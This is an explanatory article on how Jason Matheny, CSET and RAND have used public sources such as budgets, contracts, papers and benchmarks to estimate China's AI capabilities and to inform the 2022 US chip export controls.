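# Jason Matheny on assessing China's AI capabilities through open-source intelligence

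## Why Matheny founded a centre to study foreign technology from public sources

Jason Matheny is an American national security specialist who has worked mainly on how governments judge new technologies and uncertain events. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He managed several programmes there, including Open Source Indicators, which searched public data for early signs of events such as unrest and disease outbreaks. He directed the agency from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which reported in 2021. From March 2021 to June 2022 he worked on technology and national security in the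 Biden White House. Since July 2022 he has led RAND, a nonprofit research organisation of about 2,000 people.

Throughout these jobs, Matheny has complained fairly consistently that American officials decide what to do about foreign technology with little evidence, and that too few Americans study China. The complaint matters for artificial intelligence because much US policy depends on estimates of what China can do, and much of the evidence for those estimates is public.

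### Public sources and secret ones

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available material such as budgets, scientific papers, patents, contracts and news. It is unrelated to open-source software. Intelligence agencies mostly work with material they get by recruiting informants, intercepting communications or flying satellites, though a public document can matter more than a stolen one.

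An army that wants to buy software has to find a supplier, and it often leaves a public record when it does. One such record is almost useless, but thousands together show what the army is trying to do. Ryan Fedasiuk and a team at CSET went through more than 66,000 Chinese procurement records to learn how China's military uses AI. They needed no informant inside the army, but they saw only what the Chinese authorities had allowed to become public, which is a constant weakness of the method.

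Public sources are also easier to share inside government. Helen Toner, who has worked at CSET since it opened and became its interim head in 2025, explained in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that officials often cannot pass a classified report to the colleague who needs it, but can send anyone a link.

### What Matheny said he lacked

When Georgetown launched CSET in February 2019, Matheny justified the centre by citing his experience in government. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled having to decide which technologies the country should develop, which ones others might develop, and which ones called for safeguards or countermeasures. He usually had "less data and analysis than I would have liked", sometimes because there was no time, he could not reach experts, or technologists and analysts were working too far apart.

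That passage names no country, and the complaint would apply even if China had no AI industry. Matheny did ask elsewhere in the interview how the United States compared with other countries in AI capability, workforce, data and computing hardware. He was also wary of exaggeration, and worried less about the power of the AI systems of the day than about how easily people could break or fool them.

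His testimony to Congress the following year was similarly balanced. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, Matheny (2020) addressed the House Budget Committee as CSET's director and urged policymakers to use American strengths. CSET's *House Budget Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* lists these as an open society, a competitive private sector, the ability to attract talent from abroad and alliances.

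In June 2023, Matheny told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that the intelligence community "was slow to pivot toward China". The interview was published that December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He said that analysis of Chinese science and technology had moved faster than the rest, though still not fast enough, and that the study of how China's leaders make decisions had lagged furthest. He wanted to know where Xi Jinping gets his information about new risks, and how rivalries between Chinese bureaucracies shape the decision to deploy a technology. He partly blamed funding, since the US government pays for a great deal of military analysis of China and for much less work on its bureaucracy.

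Matheny said RAND had about 30 China specialists, compared with a little under 100 Soviet specialists at the height of its Cold War programme, and he wanted a China effort on the Soviet scale. These figures cover only RAND and include every kind of China expertise, so they don't measure how many Americans were following Chinese AI. They are still informative beyond RAND, because Matheny thought its 30 specialists might already be the largest group of their kind. He also worried that the sources such specialists depend on were "dwindling".

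More analysts would have solved only part of the problem Matheny described in 2019. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he recalled that tired and hungry people at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, made decisions of great consequence with no time to do research or even read very much. The intelligence that reached them had already been cut down, and a formal estimate agreed between the agencies would have taken months. The council also had no permanent team to work out how China would respond to an American move. A think tank can supply missing data and have technologists work alongside analysts, but it can do little about officials' lack of time except prepare answers before they ask for them.

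At least one of Matheny's own forecasts about Chinese AI shows why the evidence matters. In 2023, he told the United States Studies Centre that he expected China's rules on language models to make it very difficult for Chinese developers to work at the state of the art, because the authorities would want to censor output that nobody can fully predict. He cited an article that Toner had written with two colleagues. The reasoning was plausible, but the forecast now looks wrong. By 2025, Toner was telling ChinaTalk that freely available Chinese models were among the biggest threats to American companies' market share. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst on China, had not shared the earlier view. He told Congress in September 2023 that his team took no comfort from China's supposed lag in language models, since China could adapt foreign models and was also pursuing other routes to advanced AI.

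### The design of CSET

Most of the centre's early money came from Open Philanthropy, though the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and others also contributed. Open Philanthropy's first grant, awarded in January 2019, was $55 million over five years (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, a category not specific to China.

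That detail fits a theory that Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, put to Toner in 2025. He thinks CSET exists only because of Matheny, since funders of this kind had not been thinking about the security risks of China's AI growth and needed someone they already trusted to persuade them. Schneider is guessing, though Toner's memories suggest the plan looked odd at the time. She recalls that when the founders said they wanted a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, people asked whether they meant about four people.

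A large grant without a government client also left CSET free to choose its questions. At RAND, by contrast, the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, Matheny explained in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. He said RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better question perhaps a third of the time. He accepted that a smaller share of RAND's budget was unrestricted than at early CSET. The centre's funding grew after he left. The bibliography in EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists an August 2021 announcement of a new grant agreement that took the centre's funding above $100 million over five years.

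Matheny gave two reasons for starting with AI. The technology would affect security broadly, and policymakers' demand for analysis of it had outrun what think tanks could supply over the previous four years. He divided the work into three streams:

- **Scientific and industrial competitiveness.** Researchers would use investment flows, publications, data and hardware to compare the AI capabilities of different countries.
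- **Talent and knowledge.** This covered trade and workforce policy, and how companies, universities and governments can protect information from theft.
- **AI and other technologies.** Here the subject was AI's effect on fields such as cyber operations, and how competing nations might avoid accidents and miscalculation.

Matheny hired people experienced with large datasets on publications, patents and workers, and teamed them with linguists, lawyers and former officials. The early team included a former director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, and the CIA's former lead analyst of Chinese science and technology. Others had worked at the Pentagon and at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

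A task that Toner described to ChinaTalk shows why a think tank needs data scientists. Before anyone can count a company's papers or contracts, someone has to establish that "Google London" and "DeepMind" in a huge mass of text both belong to Google. Mistakes in this task, called entity resolution, make every total built on it wrong. Chinese records are harder still because translators render the same name in several ways. CSET now uses language models for the task, and its staff check the process against known answers.

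### The Chinese system and the proposed American one

CSET's first report, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), described how China obtains AI know-how from abroad. Hannas had managed the use of open sources on Chinese science at the CIA before he helped to found the centre, and Huey-meei Chang was his regular co-author. Their work led them to study the organisation China had built to read foreign research. CSET published that study, *China's STI Operations*, in January 2021, two months before Matheny left. STI stands for science and technology intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about other countries' research.

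Hannas and Chang estimate that about 100,000 people work in China's open-source intelligence system, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system is based on statutes dating back to 1958, and it helped China develop nuclear weapons. Its staff work in separate but connected organisations at every level of government, publish more than a dozen professional journals and pay close attention to what their "customers" want. Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies use them to supplement secret reporting and give science and technology a low priority. Hannas and Chang suggest that language may partly explain the difference, since the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information".

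*Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, an undated CSET memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, puts China's headcount at more than 60,000. That figure covers only open-source collectors and analysts, so the field operatives may account for part of the gap. There is no equally firm number for the United States, but Hannas said he had sometimes counted just a handful of people seriously following Chinese technology, according to The Washington Times (2023). The two systems also do different jobs, because China's exists partly to acquire foreign technology as well as to watch it. Hannas and Chang reply that an American service would have to track those acquisitions to know what China has, which narrows the difference in workload. Staff numbers also don't measure how often the judgements are right, so the comparison establishes little more than that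 China takes the work far more seriously.

They proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center within the US government. Under the memo's plan, the centre would collect and analyse public material on research worldwide, and use it to advise on where to spend research money, which international partnerships to seek and how to spot unwanted transfers of technology. A partner body could serve companies and universities. The memo is by Tarun Chhabra, Hannas, Dewey Murdick and Anna Puglisi, not Matheny. It starts from the premise that the United States carried out more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 and now carries out less than a third, so most of what American officials need to know about happens abroad.

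Chhabra and colleagues wanted the centre to be independent, like the National Science Foundation, and outside the intelligence community, partly because of the agencies' incentives and partly for legal reasons. Hannas (2023), in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, told a House subcommittee that the agencies are funded for particular kinds of secret collection, so each regards public material as an "enabler" of its own speciality. He had seen reports that drew almost entirely on open sources, with a classified snippet added to justify the budget. Title 50, the part of US law that governs the agencies, makes it hard for them to share information with outsiders, including the companies and universities that foreign collectors target. It also hinders them from comparing foreign capabilities with American ones, which is necessary to judge who is ahead.

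The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond when The Washington Times asked them about Hannas's remarks. Matheny's own experience could still be used to argue against the plan. He told Statecraft that IARPA staff weighed the advantages and disadvantages of secrecy before each programme began, and that they sometimes chose secrecy and sometimes openness. A centre without access to secrets would not have that choice, and it could not check a Chinese laboratory's published claims against intercepted messages. It would also add to the reports sent to officials who have no time to read. Publishing its findings could also lead China to restrict the sources it relied on. In May 2023 Chinese officials said they would close off some foreign access to public information because of studies by think tanks such as CSET.

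Matheny's experience with forecasting also supports the reformers. From about 2009 to 2019, thousands of intelligence analysts used a system that IARPA had started for pooling their forecasts. Working analysts liked it, and it prompted a British counterpart called Cosmic Bazaar. But by 2023 Matheny knew of nothing like it still running in the American agencies, and he thought such efforts fade unless they have senior protection and their own budget. Open-source work on foreign technology looks vulnerable in the same way. This is a strong argument for a protected budget but a weaker one for a separate agency, since a unit inside the intelligence community could also have such a budget. Hannas told Congress that if an outside centre proved impossible, he would accept a standalone unit directly under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies.

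Matheny was still asking for the centre in September 2023, more than two years after he and Chang had proposed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has since merged its National Media Exploitation Center with its Open Source Intelligence Integration Center to coordinate spending on data analysis and AI, ExecutiveBiz reports. The merged body belongs to a military intelligence agency, so it lacks the independence that Chhabra and colleagues had in mind.

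## What CSET learned from Chinese budgets, documents and contracts

One of CSET's first analyses of this kind examined an estimate of China's AI spending that was already circulating in Washington. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain the estimate, which, according to MIT Technology Review, helped spread the fear that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race.

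Commentators soon compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon's figure covered only one department's research, whereas Jamieson had not said that she meant research, or even government money. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu et al., 2020) describes the same confusion over a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin. People compared the fund with annual US federal research spending, although it did not appear to be annual, federal, devoted to research or even actual spending.

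### Estimating the AI budget

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research in 2018. Matheny was running CSET when the paper came out in December 2019, but he did not co-write it.

CSET began with the Chinese finance ministry's accounts, which recorded 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of central and local spending on science and technology. It used only the lines for basic research ($9.4 billion), applied research ($25.5 billion) and experimental development ($28.4 billion). None of these has an entry for AI, so CSET looked for programmes that publish project descriptions, estimated what share of each programme's spending went to AI, and assumed that the same share held for the rest of the budget.

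For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used data from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder in that area. They searched its 2018 grants for AI terms and found 1,268, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the money. In the foundation's own accounts for its main programme, AI made up 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. They estimated AI's share at 1 to 3%.

The evidence on applied research and development is thinner, and most of the total depends on it. Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the government invites bids for specified projects. They reviewed 40 calls for bids from October 2018 to August 2019, containing 594 projects. Of these, 85 counted as AI under a generous rule that accepted words such as "smart" and "robot", and 22 under a strict one. The calls didn't give budgets for individual projects, so they split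 each programme's money equally among its projects, which put AI's share of the funding at between 3% and 13%. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the "smart" projects would spend most of their money on hardware.

Acharya and Arnold had to estimate military research spending from a gap in the accounts. The ministry's detailed lines add up to $44.8 billion less than its total. Earlier work by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had treated money of this kind as military and found that a little under 60% of it went to research. Acharya and Arnold adopted both assumptions, though they thought it highly unlikely that all of the $44.8 billion was military. They knew of no evidence that the army favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they guessed that AI received 1 to 10% of military research spending.

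| Part of the budget | Research spending, 2018 | Share assumed to be AI | AI research spending | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Civilian applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military research | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

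Acharya and Arnold asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from these figures. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They were more confident that it was not spending tens of billions a year.

The estimate is uncertain, but it can still rule out much larger figures. To reach even $20 billion, AI would have had to account for almost a third of the research spending that the ministry itemised, and $70 billion is more than all of it. The conclusion would hold even if the shares in the table were wrong by a factor of two. Jamieson may still have been right about some broader quantity, such as everything that anyone in China spent on AI systems, but nobody can check that without knowing her method.

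### What the estimate left out

The estimate covers only government money, so it omits what Chinese technology companies spent on their own research. It also omits guidance funds, venture capital funds that the state sets up and partly finances, because the companies that receive the money spend only a fraction of it on research. Acharya and Arnold made a separate rough calculation for these funds. They found 48 with a plausible interest in AI, which together aimed to raise $628 billion. But guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, and they invest over several years. Allowing for this and guessing generously at AI's share, Acharya and Arnold arrived at $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018. The top of that range plus the top of the research range is about $16 billion, still well below the popular figure.

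The comparison with the United States is less secure. For fiscal year 2020 the US government planned to spend about $1 billion on civilian AI research in addition to the Pentagon's $4 billion, so the two governments' spending was of the same order of magnitude. MIT Technology Review went further and suggested that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. It later amended the article to treat the Chinese military figure more cautiously, which was sensible because that figure has the least evidence behind it. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) objected to separating military from civilian AI because, it argued, all AI is military AI. This is too sweeping, but an army can use civilian research, so a low military figure is weak evidence of a weak military effort.

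Colvin and colleagues, who work at a federally funded research centre in Washington, made a more damaging criticism. Colvin had commented on a draft of the CSET paper. His team studied some of the same programmes and could identify only $138 million of civilian AI research in 2018 that was even partly comparable with American spending. They estimated AI's share of the National Key R&D Programmes at 0.7%, compared with CSET's estimate of 3 to 13%.

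Most of that difference comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues used the US government's budget categories, under which a project that is mainly about robotics counts as robotics even if it involves some AI. This makes the comparison between the countries fair, but it leaves out a good deal of AI funding. The 2020 US budget had $654 million in the AI category and another $319 million of AI funding in other categories.

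Colvin and colleagues also denied that anyone could credibly estimate a national total. The grant programmes that publish enough detail account for only about 10% of China's civilian research spending, and the rest is more opaque. Analysts had also chosen programmes they knew contained AI, which may bias the result. They seem right about CSET's estimate of a "few billion dollars", which extends a small sample to the whole budget. But if the chosen programmes contain more AI than the others, the true total is lower than CSET's estimate, which would strengthen the case against $70 billion.

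CSET then collected more of the underlying documents, and in February 2021 it released its *Chinese State Council Budget Tracker*, with the 2019 budgets of 30 Chinese government bodies, more than a dozen of them in English translation. Beijing still publishes headline figures. Chen (2026), in *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, reports a central government science budget of 426 billion yuan for 2026, up 10% on the year before. That figure excludes the local spending that was in the 2018 total and does not separate out AI, so it does not update the 2019 estimate.

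### Translating Chinese documents

Acharya and Arnold had warned that many Chinese documents relevant to their question remained untranslated. CSET had its own translation team, led by Ben Murphy, who had spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst and translation manager, according to his CSET profile. The team translated some documents, such as the budgets, for particular studies. Outsiders could also request translations through a form, which CSET's *Translation Snapshot* advertises. By the time Schneider interviewed Dewey Murdick, then the centre's director, the team had translated more than 100 policy documents (*CSET*). The collection reflects what American researchers wanted to know, so it isn't a representative sample of Chinese policy.

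A 2018 series in *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, gave CSET a sharper picture of China's technological weaknesses. Xi Jinping complained in 2020 that China depended on foreigners for "chokepoint" technologies, but official documents seldom specified which technologies or which foreigners. The series was much more specific, but hardly anyone outside China had noticed it. CSET published a study of it in May 2022, after Matheny had left. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists the 35 technologies the series covered, including lithography machines for making chips, chip design software, operating systems and several kinds of steel.

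According to the newspaper's account, as CSET summarises it, many Chinese companies, both state-owned and private, bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of Chinese ones. American accounts often assume instead that Chinese companies follow Beijing's industrial policy. Another reason for the dependence was that Chinese universities made breakthroughs that never reached a factory. An analyst who looked only at research budgets would have missed both problems.

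The articles reflect one newspaper's view in 2018, and journalists who want their government to support domestic suppliers may overstate China's dependence on foreign ones. The articles also missed some dependencies, such as the foreign machines that, according to Defense One (2024), China seems to need for cutting up military-grade gallium arsenide chips.

### Counting research papers

Acharya and Arnold checked their figure for basic research by counting scientific papers. They searched Dimensions, a database of grants and publications, for Chinese articles from 2018 with any of 20 AI terms in the title or abstract. The terms ranged from "artificial intelligence" and "deep learning" to specific techniques such as "random forest". They found these terms in 3.2% of that year's Chinese articles, close to the share of grant money they had already calculated.

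The two searches agree on the order of magnitude, which is reassuring, but they used the same terms and so share the same errors. Acharya and Arnold checked the largest grants by hand and found several that mentioned a term but had little to do with AI. Other projects presumably involved AI without using any of the terms. Lists of search terms also become outdated quickly. This one does not include "large language model", which few people would have thought to add in 2019.

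CSET later built the Map of Science, which relies less on keywords. Murdick told Schneider that it sorts about 240 million articles, roughly 90% of them in Chinese or English, into clusters of papers on the same problem. About 126,000 of the roughly 240,000 clusters were active. An analyst can pick out the clusters with a lot of AI work, fast growth or military funding, and see the research around them.

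Either method can show where Chinese scientists are putting their effort and whether the amount of work is growing. But a count is a poor measure of quality, since a trivial paper adds as much to the total as an important one. It also leaves out anything a company or military laboratory decides not to publish.

### Reading military contracts

Buying a technology is closer to using it than publishing research papers about it is. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), CSET's study of Chinese procurement records, appeared seven months after Matheny left. It covers 66,207 notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020.

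Of these notices, 18,354 announced equipment contracts with public details. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. They then removed 180 that were unrelated to AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public total. The cheapest was a $1,300 "intelligent" alarm, and the most expensive was a $3 million system for managing drone data.

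About a third of the contracts (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information operations, including jamming and monitoring public opinion. Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems, about as much as the US military.

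*Harnessed Lightning* describes the $1.6 billion as a minimum, because the most expensive projects are probably secret and research spending is extra, but that claim is too strong. The figure comes from applying 1.9% to an equipment budget of about $86 billion, and the 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value. Only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price, averaging $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. The $86 billion also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, so a typical AI contract is probably smaller than a typical equipment contract. If so, the method overstates spending on AI purchases like these. The 2019 ceiling of $2.7 billion for military AI doesn't confirm the estimate, because it covers research rather than purchases.

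The study is more convincing about suppliers. Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273, most of them private companies founded after 2010, and found only 8% on US export control or sanctions lists. Some made a business of reselling foreign data or components to sanctioned Chinese defence companies. One company that had won a contract for text-processing software used chips from the American firm Nvidia in its products. An official deciding whom to add to a sanctions list can use this information without knowing the PLA's total AI budget.

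A contract is good evidence that a unit wanted something and was willing to pay for it, but not that the equipment works. The notices contain very little technical detail, and Fedasiuk and colleagues often could not tell whether an "intelligent" vehicle used machine learning or had a remote pilot. To judge the capability, an analyst would also need test results or reports of the system in use.

### China closes some of its sources

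CSET published its findings openly and put the raw contract data for *Harnessed Lightning* online. Other researchers could check the work, but Chinese officials could read it too.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that Beijing was restricting foreign access partly because of such studies. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Research on sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the military and private organisations, had apparently alarmed senior officials. The Journal named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, as sources of such research.

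Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, write that foreign researchers were having trouble renewing subscriptions to the economic data provider Wind, the company database Qichacha and CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work. CSET had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, according to its *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*. CSET researchers wrote in Time that foreigners had lost access to material including contracts, patents, dissertations and conference proceedings.

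They argued that China was harming itself, because analysts with poor data are more likely to exaggerate the threat. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) makes a similar case. Both organisations depend on the data, so they would naturally object. Still, the $70 billion story supports their argument, because CSET used Chinese budget documents to show that the Chinese government was spending less than Washington feared.

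Matheny's remark about dwindling sources came a month after the Journal's report, but he was talking about something narrower than AI data. In the conversation that Schneider and Hauser published, he was agreeing with Schneider that books based on interviews with hundreds of Chinese officials were becoming harder or even impossible to write. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) quotes a researcher who thought that the loss of research inside China mattered more than the loss of databases. In this researcher's view, no online record can replace research inside the country, and conditions had been getting worse since before the pandemic.

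The problem persists. In September 2024 the CIA's professional journal carried an article on China's "thickening information fog" (CIA, 2024). Feng and Douglas (2025) reported in *The Data Needed to Answer Is Vanishing* that Beijing had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, and that economists had turned to substitutes such as cinema takings and satellite pictures of lights at night. There is no obvious substitute for data on AI research budgets.

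Even so, a lot of material remains. In September 2023 CSET launched *ETO Scout*, which collects and summarises Chinese writing on science and technology for English speakers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou returned to how the PLA uses civilian AI.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people in Washington were astonished that a Chinese company had come so close to the best American models. Access to data was not the main difficulty in assessing China's AI capabilities at the time.

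Much of the evidence had been public for weeks. In December 2024 DeepSeek had released V3, the model from which it developed R1, along with a technical report in English that described how it trained V3 and which chips it used. ChinaTalk had published a translated interview with the company's founder the month before. Anyone who followed Chinese AI closely knew that DeepSeek was a serious laboratory.

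CSET's budget and contract studies would have been little help in spotting DeepSeek. Its money came from a Chinese hedge fund, so estimates of government research spending would have missed it, and the company did not exist when the PLA published its 2020 contracts. A count of papers would have included the V3 report but not shown its importance. Somebody had to read it, understand why it mattered and get busy officials to pay attention. Many of those officials probably also expected censorship and a shortage of advanced chips to hold Chinese developers back.

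Even after the release, DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3, about $5.6 million, caused much the same trouble as Jamieson's number had. Commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, but it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

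## Matheny's conclusions about competition and the 2022 chip controls

While Matheny ran CSET, he and his co-authors argued in a technology policy report that accounts of China's advantages in AI development and data were greatly exaggerated, and they recommended more American spending on basic research. "We should double down on our asymmetrical strengths," he said about the report, in press coverage that CSET reproduced. The report was probably *Meeting the China Challenge*, which a working group from the University of California San Diego and the Asia Society published in November 2020. ChinaFile, the Asia Society's magazine, introduced it with similar questions, such as whether China or the United States was ahead in AI and how to keep American leadership in fundamental research.

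The claim about data was popular at the time. Meng, in *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, summed it up as the idea that data was the new oil and China the new Opec. Matheny replied that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A barrel of oil can fuel almost any engine, but data is mostly useful for tasks like the one it came from. Millions of shopping records from Shanghai will help a company recommend products to people there, but won't help a navy detect submarines. Meng reported that the think tank MacroPolo had reached a similar view. It identified five things that make data valuable for AI, and found that China led on some and trailed on others.

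Language models have since weakened the argument. Alperovitch, a security specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that leading models trained on generic data routinely beat smaller models trained on specialised data. Text from the web has proved useful for many purposes, so some data is fairly general. Matheny's conclusion still holds, but now because developers in any country can collect most of that text, and a large population gives China little advantage.

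### The 2021 commission and Matheny's later statements

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members included Matheny, sounded much more alarmed in its final report of March 2021. It warned that the United States was unprepared for competition in AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. It wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, to $16 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. The government spent about $3.3 billion in 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

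The two reports are mostly consistent. One described where the countries stood and the other where they were heading, and a country can be well ahead while losing ground. Both also recommended more research funding. They differ in how alarming they are, but the commission's wording had to be acceptable to 15 people, so its tone is poor evidence of what Matheny would have written alone.

His statements from RAND fall somewhere between the two. In his June 2023 conversation with Schneider, he was wary of a crash programme to build more capable AI, which he thought might do more harm than good without a deep foundation in safety and security. That March, he had testified to a Senate committee on *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He said the United States was the current leader, but that this might change because China aimed to become the main centre of AI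 innovation by 2030. His 2020 testimony to the House Budget Committee had focused more on what the United States should do at home. CSET lists making chips in the United States and pairing public with private research among his main points.

### Why chips are a choke point

Matheny told Schneider that semiconductors are unusual because they are "a real choke point with wide and deep moats" in the supply chain. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, with machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A country can copy an algorithm from a published paper, but if it loses access to any of these steps, it has to reproduce decades of specialised engineering.

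Chips are also general-purpose, which Matheny said data was not. The same processors can train a chatbot, simulate a weapon or search surveillance video. Restricting them therefore affects many military projects at once, but it also affects ordinary companies.

CSET had studied the supply chain in detail before the Biden administration took office. Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) advised against controls on general AI software and data, and favoured controls on chipmaking equipment. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Flynn argued that if China could not buy the equipment, it would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply military users or the security services. Khan argued for allied controls on equipment again in *Securing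 Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021). Matheny was director when all three papers appeared but did not co-write them.

The commission reached similar conclusions about equipment and recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Its director of research, Chris McGuire, told The Wire China (2025) that his team saw a choke point and, after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese company Huawei, the legal tools to use it.

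### From analysis to policy

Several of these people joined the White House in 2021. Khan, McGuire, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, worked there. Matheny did too, holding three posts at once across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Critics have since blamed this network for encouraging the idea of an AI race. Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra played a key role in designing the controls.

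According to Chivvis (2026), a history of Biden's China strategy, the council's technology staff settled on their approach in the summer of 2021 and had a first plan by the end of that year. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit, helped persuade officials to act. The rules came out on 7 October 2022, four months after Matheny left.

The October rules restricted three things:

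- **AI chips.** Exporters needed a licence to sell China chips above certain thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data. Officials would normally refuse it. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were above both thresholds.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** The rules covered the machines and expertise that China needed to make advanced chips itself.
- **Supercomputers.** China could not freely buy parts for its largest machines.

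The rules also applied to many goods made abroad with American technology, so that a Taiwanese factory could not simply fill the gap.

The 2022 controls went further than CSET's researchers had proposed in 2020, when they wanted China to keep buying most foreign chips. The White House first planned to control equipment, then extended the plan to AI chips. It also gave up the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Chivvis explains that officials expected AI to improve quickly with computing power and thought China could make up for older chips by buying many of them.

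Matheny described the decision in *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, another part of the 2023 conversation. A team worked through "moves and counter-moves, costs and benefits" in detail. It had people who understood which technical thresholds mattered, with help from the national laboratories, and it could draw on existing work by CSET and other think tanks.

Matheny said that the agencies reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, which slightly oversimplifies how they came to agree. Chivvis found that they agreed on the need for controls but argued for months over how far to go. The Treasury, which objected most loudly, thought that China would catch up anyway, and that cutting it off would push it to build its own chips and deprive the United States of its leverage. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had some sympathy with this view.

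Like Khan and Flynn in their 2020 paper, the Treasury valued China's dependence on foreign chips. But Khan and Flynn relied on equipment controls to preserve that dependence, while the Treasury relied on trade. The council's staff answered that Xi was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, and Biden sided with them.

Nobody has published the team's forecasts of what China would do, so outsiders can see what happened afterwards but can't tell whether it surprised the people who wrote the rules. This gap is awkward because Matheny offers the policy as an example of good analysis and has spent much of his career promoting forecasts that people can check.

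### How far Chinese models trail

The simplest test is whether Chinese models have fallen behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 depend heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April and reported results that put it about two months behind the American frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a lag of about eight months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer had seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored nearly the same on well-known mathematics contests.

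This helps to explain a much smaller figure, the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI cautions that it is hard for benchmarks to keep pace with the models. When several models get almost everything right on a test, their scores no longer show which is better.

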